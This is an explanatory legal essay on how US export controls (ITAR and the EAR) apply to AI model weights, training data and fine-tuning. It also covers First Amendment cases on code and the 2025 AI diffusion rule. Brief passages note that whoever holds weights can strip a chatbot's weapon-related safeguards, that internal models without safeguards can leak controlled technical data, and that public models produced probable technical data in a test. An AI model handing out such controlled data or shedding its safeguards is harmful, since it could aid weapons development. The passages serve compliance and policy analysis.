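To be technical data, a file must meet the general definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* and, under each category's technical-data paragraph, be "directly related" to one of the listed articles. For most files in the folder, the test is whether they are software for the pod or information "required for" work such as developing, operating or testing it. Under the ITAR definitions reprinted by Lexaris, software includes algorithms and logic flow.

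The rules still don't define "directly related", although the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in 2016 that the State Department expected to address the phrase in a separate proposal. Lawyers therefore have to rely on its ordinary meaning. A calibration guide for the pod's cameras is directly related to the pod and a textbook on optics is not, but much machine-learning work falls between the two.

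### The base model

The original model is almost certainly outside the ITAR. When an entry covers only specially designed items, eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* excludes software that a company developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind. It also excludes software developed for use with both listed and unlisted items. The company has to prove either exclusion with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. A contractor's later purchase of the model does not change that evidence.

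The list's structure supports the same conclusion. Each relevant category has a paragraph (x), which lets an exporter include items "subject to the EAR used in or with defense articles" on a State Department licence application. That paragraph would be pointless if putting a commercial product in a weapon always made it a munition. The pod containing the model is an ITAR item, but another copy of the same model on a commercial server is not.

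Roth, the Tennessee professor, argued that his next tests would use a commercial aircraft, but the argument failed because the project's final aim was a military drone. The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuning from the first experiment, even if the engineers test the result on a hobby drone, but not to a model the company had already trained for general use.

The base model would be more likely to be controlled if the Air Force had paid for it. Category XI(a)(7) covers developmental electronic equipment and systems that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later. It excludes systems already in production and those that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. It is debatable whether a model alone is an electronic "system," so a careful company would have its contract state that the model is for both uses.

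The EAR therefore governs the base model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June 2026 order to Anthropic may have been the first time Commerce treated a model itself, rather than weights or source code, as controlled technology. Without such an order, an unlisted commercial model ordinarily needs no licence for Poland, and the engineer may open it.

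### The training data

Whether training data counts as technical data depends on its content. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that a dataset may qualify if it reflects the performance of listed systems, encodes targeting parameters or includes simulations of controlled missions. The firm cites no State Department ruling, but its view follows from the definition of technical data, which covers information in any format.

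Recordings from the pod's prototype cameras are very likely technical data because they show the sensors' resolution, noise and range, and the contractor needs them to develop and test the pod. Photographs from a commercial satellite service are not technical data if anyone can subscribe without restriction, because they are then in the public domain, even when they are used for a weapon.

Public photographs are a difficult case when the engineers have selected and labelled them. Suppose they have marked each vehicle's type and added many scenes in which the pod had previously failed. The labels and the selection have never been public, and someone developing the pod would need them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* similarly argues that an AI system can create new controlled information by assembling scattered public facts into structured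 guidance. On that reasoning, the company could give the Polish engineer the photographs, but not the labels or the list of failures.

Some datasets could be controlled separately under Category XIII, which covers technical data for making defense articles harder to detect. A set of infrared images made to test the camouflage of American vehicles could be covered even if nobody used it to train the pod's model.

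### The fine-tuned weights

The fine-tuned weights are very likely technical data, either as software directly related to the pod or as information required for its operation. Under the EAR, by contrast, it can matter whether weights resemble source code or object code. Friling Law adds that the government is unlikely to regard an AI layer that identifies targets or guides weapons as commercially separable from the weapon.

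A company might still escape the controls if the fine-tuning was trivial. Software is not "specially designed" if it has the same function and performance as software used with an unlisted product already in production, and the same or equivalent form and fit. Its form is "equivalent" if the developer changed it solely for fit, which for software means the ability to connect with something else. Engineers who had only taught the model to give its answers in the pod's message format would have a decent argument that it was still a commercial model, but teaching it to recognise tanks under camouflage nets would change its performance. Even the engineers who changed only the message format would be arguing partly by analogy, because the exclusion applies to the term "specially designed" and the technical-data paragraphs use "directly related".

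Models that analyse signals have a clearer status. The State Department rewrote Category XI(b) in 2014, then realised that exporters might think the new wording excluded intelligence-analytics software that the State Department (2026) says "has been and remains controlled". It issued a temporary correction adding systems and software that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. KPMG's *U.S. State Department extends temporary modification of USML Category XI(b)* (2026) reports that the department has extended the correction for two years from August 30, 2026. A model fine-tuned to interpret intercepted radio traffic for an intelligence agency could therefore be on the list as software, even if it isn't part of a larger system.

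### Are weights technical data because of what they were trained on?

Now suppose the contractor trains a second model to answer warehouse staff's questions about stock. The training data is the company's whole document archive, which includes unclassified maintenance manuals for the pod. The model has no military purpose, but the law is unsettled on whether the manuals make its weights technical data.

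As of late 2026, the State Department appears not to have published an answer. Just Security reports that neither State nor Commerce has issued authoritative guidance even on the narrower question of AI outputs. State may have answered some companies privately. In a presentation, its industry advisory group, the Defense Trade Advisory Group (DTAG 2012), complained that companies learned "anecdotally" of advisory opinions with broad reach and urged the department to post them online. Even a published opinion would have limited force, since under the regulations an advisory opinion does not bind the department to grant or deny an authorisation.

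The best argument for control comes from the integration rule, which keeps a defense article under the ITAR after someone incorporates it into an item that is not on the list. "Defense article" includes technical data. Pasting a maintenance manual into a commercial handbook does not remove the manual from control, so perhaps training a commercial model on it does not either. The definition also covers technical data stored in any physical form, and "other items that reveal technical data". If a user can get the pod's repair procedure by asking the model, the weights look very much like a storage medium. Anyone who holds the weights can also keep querying the model without the filters or logs of the company's service.

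On the other hand, training on a document adjusts a large set of numbers and may leave no recoverable trace of the document in them. If nobody can extract the manual from the weights, the weights are hardly information "required for" maintaining the pod. The Munitions List's drafters also knew how to control an article by its origins. Parts of Categories XI and XII cover components under development "using classified information", and Category XIII covers "derived versions" of certain software that moves data between security domains. The list has no similar general rule for things developed with unclassified technical data.

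An experiment by the Law Reform Institute complicates both arguments. According to Just Security, the institute worked with an ITAR expert who had done classification analyses for the State Department. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category of defense article. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate. Still, if the ability to produce technical data were enough to make a model's weights technical data, the ITAR might already cover the leading commercial models, and the government has not treated them that way.

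The most sensible test is whether a person holding the weights can recover the controlled information that went into them. If the warehouse model can reproduce the repair procedure, the contractor should treat its weights as technical data. If serious attempts at extraction fail, the better reading is that the weights are not technical data. Relying on that reading is still risky, because extraction methods improve and may later reveal that the model retained a lot of controlled information.

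The contractor can reduce the risk by asking for a formal determination. State then consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the item's form, fit, function, performance and design history. Until such a ruling on weights is public, prosecutors would find it hard to prove a criminal case against an employee who honestly thought the warehouse model was commercial, but the government could still impose a civil penalty.

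### The evaluation results and the integration manual

Evaluation results range from general claims to detailed engineering records. "The pod recognises most military vehicles in daylight" is close to basic marketing information or a general system description, both of which the definition of technical data excludes. A table of error rates by distance, camera angle, weather and type of camouflage is very likely technical data, because the engineers need it to test and modify the pod.

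That table would also help an enemy to hide, but the legal test is whether information is required to design, operate or repair an item. Some harmful facts don't meet that test. A list of software settings may meet it, and so be technical data, even if no adversary would learn much from the list.

An evaluator's final test scores for a defense article can be technical data under the ITAR, because the definition of technical data has no exception for final results. The separate definition of "engineering analysis", which covers the methods and tools for judging a defense article's performance, includes a statement that "final analytical results" may be provided. Evaluators could misread this as permission to share test scores, but it only limits what counts as "engineering analysis".

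The integration manual is the easiest of the five to classify. The definition expressly mentions instructions and documentation, and the contractor needs the manual to assemble, operate and maintain the pod. A chapter copied from the base model's public documentation would not be technical data by itself. The Polish engineer could read that chapter on the company's website, but she could not have the rest of the manual without approval.

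Leaking the manual online would probably not solve her problem, because public release needs the approval of the "cognizant" government agency. According to NNSA, the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons, the State Department takes "cognizant" to mean having legal authority over the information's dissemination. Neither an employee nor the contractor can give that approval.

### Revealing misuse and revealing how the system works

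Much of what an insider might want to disclose about a military AI system is not technical data. Stony Brook University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* notes that not all information on military subjects qualifies. Suppose an employee learns that a police force borrowed the pod and pointed it at a demonstration without legal authority. Building or running a pod does not require knowing the date, the place, the officials' names, that the system identified people's cars, or that managers ignored a complaint about the incident.

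Saying that the pod mistook a school bus for a troop carrier describes an event, but explaining which heat patterns and confidence threshold caused the mistake, and how to retrain the model to avoid it, probably conveys technical data. The risk is greater with documents than with speech, because an incident report that proves misuse may also contain camera settings or test results. The employee can often make the same accusation in a summary that leaves those details out.

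This distinction doesn't matter for classified information, which is technical data if it relates to a defense article, whether or not anyone needs it to design or operate the article. If the government has classified the fact that the pod flew over the demonstration, that fact may be technical data, and the employee also has to worry about the laws on classified information.

### Defense services

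The Polish engineer could be involved in an unlicensed export even if she receives none of the files. If American colleagues teach her to fine-tune the model for the pod, their teaching may be a defense service, as in the charge over Roth's student running tests. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* also covers giving technical data to foreign persons and providing military training to foreign forces.

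A defense service can rely entirely on public information. Suppose an American engineer spends a week at a foreign defense ministry, using only published papers to help its staff adapt an openly published model to find targets for their drones. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns its faculty that public-domain information, including the results of fundamental research, can be part of a defense service if they use it to train or aid a foreign military unit. The drones can be defense articles even if they are foreign-made, because the ITAR's definition includes foreign-made items that fit the US Munitions List.

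There is a respectable argument that help based on public information needs no approval. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, information in the public domain is not subject to ITAR controls. DTAG complained that treating instruction from public data as a defense service undermined what should be a safe harbour. But the paragraph on assistance does not mention technical data, and the next paragraph covers furnishing it separately. That suggests that the ITAR control the help itself, regardless of where the helper learned it, so the engineer at the ministry should assume she needs approval.

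The definition still requires assistance with one of the listed activities, or military training. Telling someone that a pod exists, or that an agency abused it, does not help them design, test or use one.

In July 2024 the State Department proposed a new definition of "defense service" and more specific controls on military, cyber and intelligence assistance to foreign persons. As of June 2026 the old definition was still in force.

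### Enforcement against employers and employees

Companies settled the largest recent cases over access to technical data. In February 2024 the State Department announced that Boeing would pay $51 million to resolve 199 violations, including unauthorised exports of technical data to foreign employees and contractors. Three employees at Boeing facilities in China had downloaded ITAR data 25 times between 2013 and 2017. Boeing had disclosed the violations voluntarily, and the department suspended $24 million of the penalty on condition that the company spend it on compliance.

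That August, the defense company RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750 violations, according to the State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* reported that RTX had disclosed the violations itself, and that they were largely inadvertent and took place between August 2017 and September 2023. Defense One's *RTX fined $200M for exporting defense tech to China, Russia, Iran* (2024) reported that employees had travelled abroad with technical data about aircraft and other weapons, and that RTX could spend half of the money on compliance.

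Each settlement comes to roughly $260,000 per violation, about a fifth of the current civil maximum. In a smaller case that year, also over foreign employees' access to technical data, the metal-parts manufacturer Precision Castparts settled with the department for $3 million.

The RTX violations most relevant to an AI company may be the exports that resulted from misclassifying items. Diaz Trade Law's *ICYMI State Department Reaches $200M Settlement with RTX Corporation for Export Violations* lists these alongside the trips abroad. A company that mislabels its fine-tuned weights as EAR99 and opens the folder to everyone could commit the same violation many times in a week.

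These administrative settlements with the companies did not involve charges against individual employees. The Justice Department brought a separate criminal case against RTX's subsidiary Raytheon, which entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. The export part of that case concerned payments that Raytheon had failed to disclose in licence applications, not employees' access to technical data.

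People have gone to prison for this kind of export. Wei Sun, a Raytheon engineer, took a company laptop containing missile-guidance data to China. He pleaded guilty to violating the Arms Export Control Act, which applied to him even though he was a naturalised US citizen, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison.

Just Security points out that a foreign employee of an AI company may also get technical data from an internal model that lacks the public version's safeguards. An ordinary access plan misses this risk, because the Polish engineer could receive controlled information about the pod from the model without opening the folder. Just Security recommends a technology control plan that includes staff screening, training, audits and comprehensive logs of what employees ask internal models. The logs could help a company find a violation early.

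## Encryption software and gun files: publishing as an export

Putting a file on a public website makes it available in almost every country. The State Department has treated such uploads as exports since the 1990s, so an American may need a licence to publish certain software or technical data. Courts have let the government control what Americans privately give to foreign companies and agents, but have never settled whether it can require a licence to publish.

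The difficulty is the First Amendment's rule against prior restraint. Courts presume that requiring people to get official permission before they speak is unconstitutional, even for some speech that the government could punish afterwards.

### Edler and the Justice Department's doubts

The leading case is *United States v. Edler Industries*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1978. Edler, an American aerospace company, contracted to give a French company data and technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused to license the exports, and Edler went ahead anyway. According to the opinion, the trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he spend ten weekends in a "jail-type institution".

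The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. It agreed that the government could control technical information, because controls on arms exports would achieve little if anyone could send the blueprints abroad. But it read the rules narrowly to avoid interfering with ordinary scientific exchange. According to the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), the court limited them to data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended to put it to military use. On that reading, the law controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company get military equipment, and the First Amendment did not protect Edler's help merely because it was given in words.

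In May 1978, John Harmon of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote President Carter's science adviser a memorandum titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. He concluded that requiring licences for cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. He thought the State Department might fix the problem by setting more precise licensing standards and taking responsibility for getting prompt court review whenever it blocked a communication.

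Theodore Olson, who wrote the 1981 opinion, tried to define the constitutional limit. He thought the government could require a licence for technical help given under an arrangement with a foreign company, and probably for technical data used to promote arms sales. It generally could not require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, merely because someone might take the information abroad and make weapons with it. Olson compared the difference to that between conspiracy and assembly, and allowed for exceptions such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

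Three years later, the State Department had a new draft. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), Larry Simms found that the draft still covered the lecturer and the engineer. Simms thought the willfulness requirement in criminal cases might narrow the rules enough, but was not certain. These opinions advise federal agencies and do not bind courts, and the State Department kept its licensing system.

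### The encryption disputes

Until the end of 1996, most strong encryption software was on the Munitions List. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors in California spent about three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether uploading PGP was an export. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, which people abroad could buy and scan.

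Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged this difference between paper and software. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with pages of printed source code, and the department ruled that it was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said it needed a licence. It rejected his First Amendment argument, saying that it controlled the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications", whatever information the disk might contain. It also dismissed the Justice Department's opinions as irrelevant, because they concerned technical data and the disk held software.

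In March 1996, Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that source code with its explanatory comments was speech, but upheld the licence requirement because it targeted what the code could do, not any idea it expressed. The government then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and the appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. No appeals court ever decided whether Karn's disk was speech.

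Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish its source code and the paper describing it. The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1996) repeated the government's argument that it was controlling function, not content. In December 1996, District Judge Patel held that requiring a licence for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She rejected most of Bernstein's other arguments, including that the definition of "export" was too vague or too broad.

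A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel on prior restraint in May 1999, by which time the dispute concerned the EAR. The opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) explains the panel's reasoning. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive "as employed by those in the field of cryptography", who used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it that way. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes shared it to explain their work.

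The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which therefore has no legal force. The rehearing never took place, because Commerce relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000. Bernstein was still pursuing the suit in 2002, when he told the court in *Bernstein Declaration in Opposition* about a recent $95,000 fine for unlicensed encryption exports. The court dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against him. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled with Bernstein when the rules were relaxed, which seems to be wrong.

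The surviving appeals ruling for a code publisher is *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code for a course. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence for an electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score. It did not strike down the export rules, but told the trial court to review them under intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech incidentally to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, if it restricts no more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a ban on distributing a program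 for unlocking encrypted DVDs.

Programmers got most of what they wanted from the regulators. After 2000, they could usually publish encryption source code online if they emailed the government a copy or a link. Since 2021, they have had to send that email only for non-standard encryption.

### Gun files and the State Department's 2015 proposal

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days the State Department demanded that the company take the files down until the department decided whether they were ITAR technical data. The company complied and asked for a decision, which took about two years.

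Defense Distributed sued in May 2015. A month later, the State Department proposed adding its view of online publication to the ITAR. Under the proposal, technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made it public without authorisation from the State Department, the Defense Department's security reviewers or another official with the necessary authority. Anyone who exported such data, knowing that its publication was unauthorised, would also have violated the rules. An engineer in Ohio with that knowledge could have committed a violation by emailing a foreign friend a file that a stranger had already posted online.

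The department said the approval requirement stated existing law more clearly. The Justice Department had taken a different view of public information in 1984, when Simms wrote that he could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict its export. But Simms was discussing data that a federal agency had released, so his view might not apply to a leak.

The State Department left the proposal out of the new definitions it issued in June 2016 and has not adopted it since. But it still held the view behind the proposal, so the dispute over unapproved uploads was not resolved.

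Defense Distributed's own suit did not settle the question either. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to stop the State Department from enforcing its rules while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech, but weighed the harm of a wrong decision either way. The company could still publish the files later if a court wrongly blocked them for a time, but people abroad would keep them for good if a court wrongly allowed publication. Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the government's action a prior restraint. The majority's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to the weights of an AI model, because nobody can recall them after thousands of people have made copies.

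In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to allow publication and to pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the government's permission to publish the day before the company planned to release its files. He later set that permission aside because the State Department had not notified Congress or adequately explained its reversal. Because he ruled on procedural grounds, he did not need to decide whether the files were speech.

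In 2020 the government moved many non-military guns to Commerce's list. The EAR normally doesn't cover files that are freely available online, so Commerce wrote an exception that keeps gun files subject to the EAR if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against the transfer to Commerce's list, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it.

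The most recent ruling concerns a state law, New Jersey's ban on distributing gun-printing code to unlicensed people in the state. In February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all its files were speech. Krause, writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The publisher has to show how a law restricts an expressive use. Defense Distributed had listed file types without explaining what they communicated, and had declined a chance to add details, so it lost without the court ruling on the files themselves.

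The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about whether communicative code is covered "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

### Why Chi Mak lost

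None of these decisions helped Chi Mak, the engineer convicted of trying to send submarine technology to China. In October 2005 federal agents arrested his brother at Los Angeles airport, on his way to board a flight to China with an encrypted disk of Mak's documents. Mak argued on appeal that the Arms Export Control Act violated the First Amendment. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the conviction. It relied on *Edler* and treated the law as a control on sending military technology abroad, regardless of any opinions in the documents.

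Both cases involved licensing, since Mak's crime was exporting without a licence. But Bernstein wanted to publish to anyone interested. If he had to wait for permission, so did the public, and an official could prevent the discussion by delaying an answer. Mak was secretly delivering documents to one country, and no public discussion depended on that. A jury examined the delivery afterwards, and prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he acted willfully.

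The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on a similar contrast in its 1981 *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*. It concluded that the rules could cover far more conduct if they punished people after the fact than if they required a licence first.

An AI engineer who secretly sends model weights to a company in Shanghai would be in much the same position as Mak. One who publishes an essay on training methods would have a much better constitutional defence, even if the essay contained controlled technology. Someone prosecuted for speaking without a required licence can generally argue that the licensing system was itself unconstitutional. It would be a frightening argument to test, though, because the penalty for losing could be years in prison. (A leak to a reporter falls between these examples, and a later section deals with it.)

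### Are model weights speech?

No US appeals court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The Commerce Department avoided one version of the question in 2025, when it excluded models with published weights from its export controls.

Rozenshtein makes the best-known case that weights are functional. He compares a toy model's source code, which anyone with basic Python can follow, with a list of its weights, which even a skilled engineer cannot understand by reading. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. He accepts that researchers can learn from weights by analyzing them computationally, but replies that people can learn from almost any object. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to give someone one to take apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Krause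 relied on the same article by Kerr in 2026, which makes the argument considerably stronger in the Third Circuit than it was when Rozenshtein wrote.

On the other side, several advocacy groups have argued that the First Amendment limits controls on published models, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024). The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) extends the argument to the use of open models. In a joint comment quoted by Rozenshtein, a coalition led by CDT and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

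The best version of this argument starts from the fact that researchers publish weights so that others can repeat an experiment, look for hidden behaviour or work out what particular parts of a model do. The *Bernstein* majority relied on the same kind of evidence about cryptographers. People cannot read weights directly, but this does not defeat the argument, since in *Corley* the Second Circuit was willing to protect even object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. Rozenshtein replies that, despite these scientific uses, weights are still used mainly for inference, meaning running the model on new inputs.

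An article in Lawfare makes a different argument, based on what language models produce. It contends that laws aimed at large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The claim does not extend to systems built to play Go or fold proteins. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because it consists of object code, and that users may have a similar right to use a model. But he answers that most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights. That answer is weaker when the government also restricts cloud access, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

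Krause's test makes the answer depend on the particular disclosure. Here is how it might apply to two disclosures of weights:

| What the court considers | A lab publishes a small model for other researchers to study | An employee secretly sends a commercial model to a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Weights, with source code and a paper | Weights alone |
| How the recipient uses it | Examines and tests its internal workings | Runs it |
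| Who is communicating with whom | Researchers with other researchers | A supplier with a customer |
| Purpose | Supporting a scientific claim | Providing a working product |
| What it communicates | Evidence for the paper's findings | Very little |

The lab has a good argument that the First Amendment covers its release, while the employee has almost none. For most releases of large open models, the argument is weaker than the lab's but stronger than the employee's, because scientists study the weights but many more people only run them.

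Even a ruling that weights are speech would not end the government's power to control them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the case law when it says courts consistently apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on code. *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, and national security is an important government interest under that test. A publisher would probably have a better argument about procedure. Harmon wanted precise standards and prompt court review in 1978, and the Export Control Reform Act still exempts most of Commerce's licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

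## The AI diffusion rule: a control on model weights, 2025-2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the largest closed-weight models, meaning models whose weights nobody has published. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, although many accounts treat the May announcement as the repeal. The difference matters to anyone who sent weights abroad in those 18 months.

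The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. BIS wanted to control the chips needed to train an advanced model and the weights that training produces, because a hostile government would find these hardest to get elsewhere. Model architectures and supporting code are often public, and reverse engineering them can be much easier than training new weights. Someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make a weapon. And because weights are easy to copy, a single diversion could spread them around the world.

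The entry therefore covered only weights. An employee who described an unreleased model's architecture or training methods to a foreign colleague was not exporting anything listed under 4E091. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on ordinary use of a model through an app or an API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

### Which models the entry covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters were any values the model learned in training. The entry set no minimum quantity, so read literally, it covered a file with a tenth of a model's weights as well as a complete copy.

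Operations were the mathematical steps of training. Exporters had to count the first, largest stage of training and everything after it, including fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data. In the entry's example of a simple network with N parameters, running one piece of training data through the network takes about 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations.

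The same formula gives a rough estimate for a language model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is just over the rule's threshold.

The entry included a rule meant to stop companies from staying below the line by using a large model to write the training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the company had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the company had to add the operations spent on training that model too. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on text from an older model with unpublished weights that had taken 5 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would have been at least 1.4 ×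 10²⁶, so the entry would have covered the new model.

Few employees would have known whether a training run had passed 10²⁶ operations, although the company's computing records would have shown it. Under the *Roth* test, a prosecutor would not have needed to prove that an engineer who copied the weights knew the run's total.

### Open models and models built from them

The entry did not cover published weights, because the EAR do not control published technology. BIS also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now".

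A second exclusion let the threshold rise over time. The entry did not cover a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. An exporter could rely on official guidance to decide whether the exclusion applied, or ask BIS to classify the model.

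The entry covered closed models built from open ones only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the benchmark figure just described, whichever was higher. An article in the National Law Review interpreted the percentage more simply, as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

Suppose a company in early 2025 downloaded the best open model, which had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and this was also the benchmark figure. A quarter of that is 2 × 10²⁵, which is less than the fixed number, 2.5 × 10²⁵. The company could therefore use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ more operations to train the model further, and the entry would not cover the result even if the company kept it closed.

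| Best open model at the time | Company's additional training | Additional training allowed | Total training | Did 4E091 cover the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (a new release) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |

In the last row, another developer has published a much larger model. The company has changed nothing, but its model is no longer controlled, because its additional training is now below the higher limit and its total is below the new benchmark figure. A Chinese lab could have removed an American model from the entry by publishing a larger one.

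The first row also shows why relying on summaries of the rule is risky. In its explanation at the front of the rule, BIS gave the fixed number as 2 × 10²⁵, a figure at which the entry would have covered the company's model. But the number in the entry itself was 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the text of a regulation prevails over its introduction.

### Licences and the exception for favoured countries

Exporting covered weights to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom, required a licence. The requirement also applied to some models trained abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR.

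*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in the online archive AGORA, lists 18 favoured foreign destinations along with the United States. Twelve are in Europe, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and the other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it would presume approval of licences for these destinations. It would presume denial if the recipient's headquarters, or its ultimate parent company's, was anywhere else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India.

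Recipients from the favoured countries often did not need a licence at all. License Exception AIA (for "Artificial Intelligence Authorization") allowed exports of weights to companies with headquarters there. The company could even receive the weights in a third country, as long as it was not Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In return, the company had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security conditions:

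- The building and its computer systems had to meet the government's standards for highly sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a roving guard around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, that connection had to be a narrow, secured API.
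- The operator had to vet everyone with access and run a programme for detecting insider threats.

Exporters had until January 15, 2026 to comply with these conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

A large cloud company could meet such conditions, but an individual could not. Although Germany was on the list, an engineer who sent weights to a friend in Berlin could not have used the exception, because the friend was not a company with a headquarters and would have kept the weights on a home laptop rather than in a guarded data centre.

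### Foreign employees, contractors and reporters

American AI companies employ so many foreign researchers that requiring a licence for every foreign person who saw the weights inside the United States would have been very disruptive. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations.

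The term comes from another part of the EAR, section 734.20. It covers anyone a company employs for at least a year. It also covers contract workers who have a long-term relationship with the company, work full time and only for it, follow its direction, work at its premises or wherever it assigns them, and sign a nondisclosure certification.

A French citizen who had worked for two years as a staff engineer at a San Francisco AI company would have qualified for the exemption, so the company could have let the engineer inspect the weights in its office without a licence. The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered, so France's place on the list did not matter, and a Chinese colleague with the same job would also have qualified. But the exemption covered only deemed exports. Flying to Paris with the weights on a laptop would have been an actual export, which needed either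 a licence or License Exception AIA.

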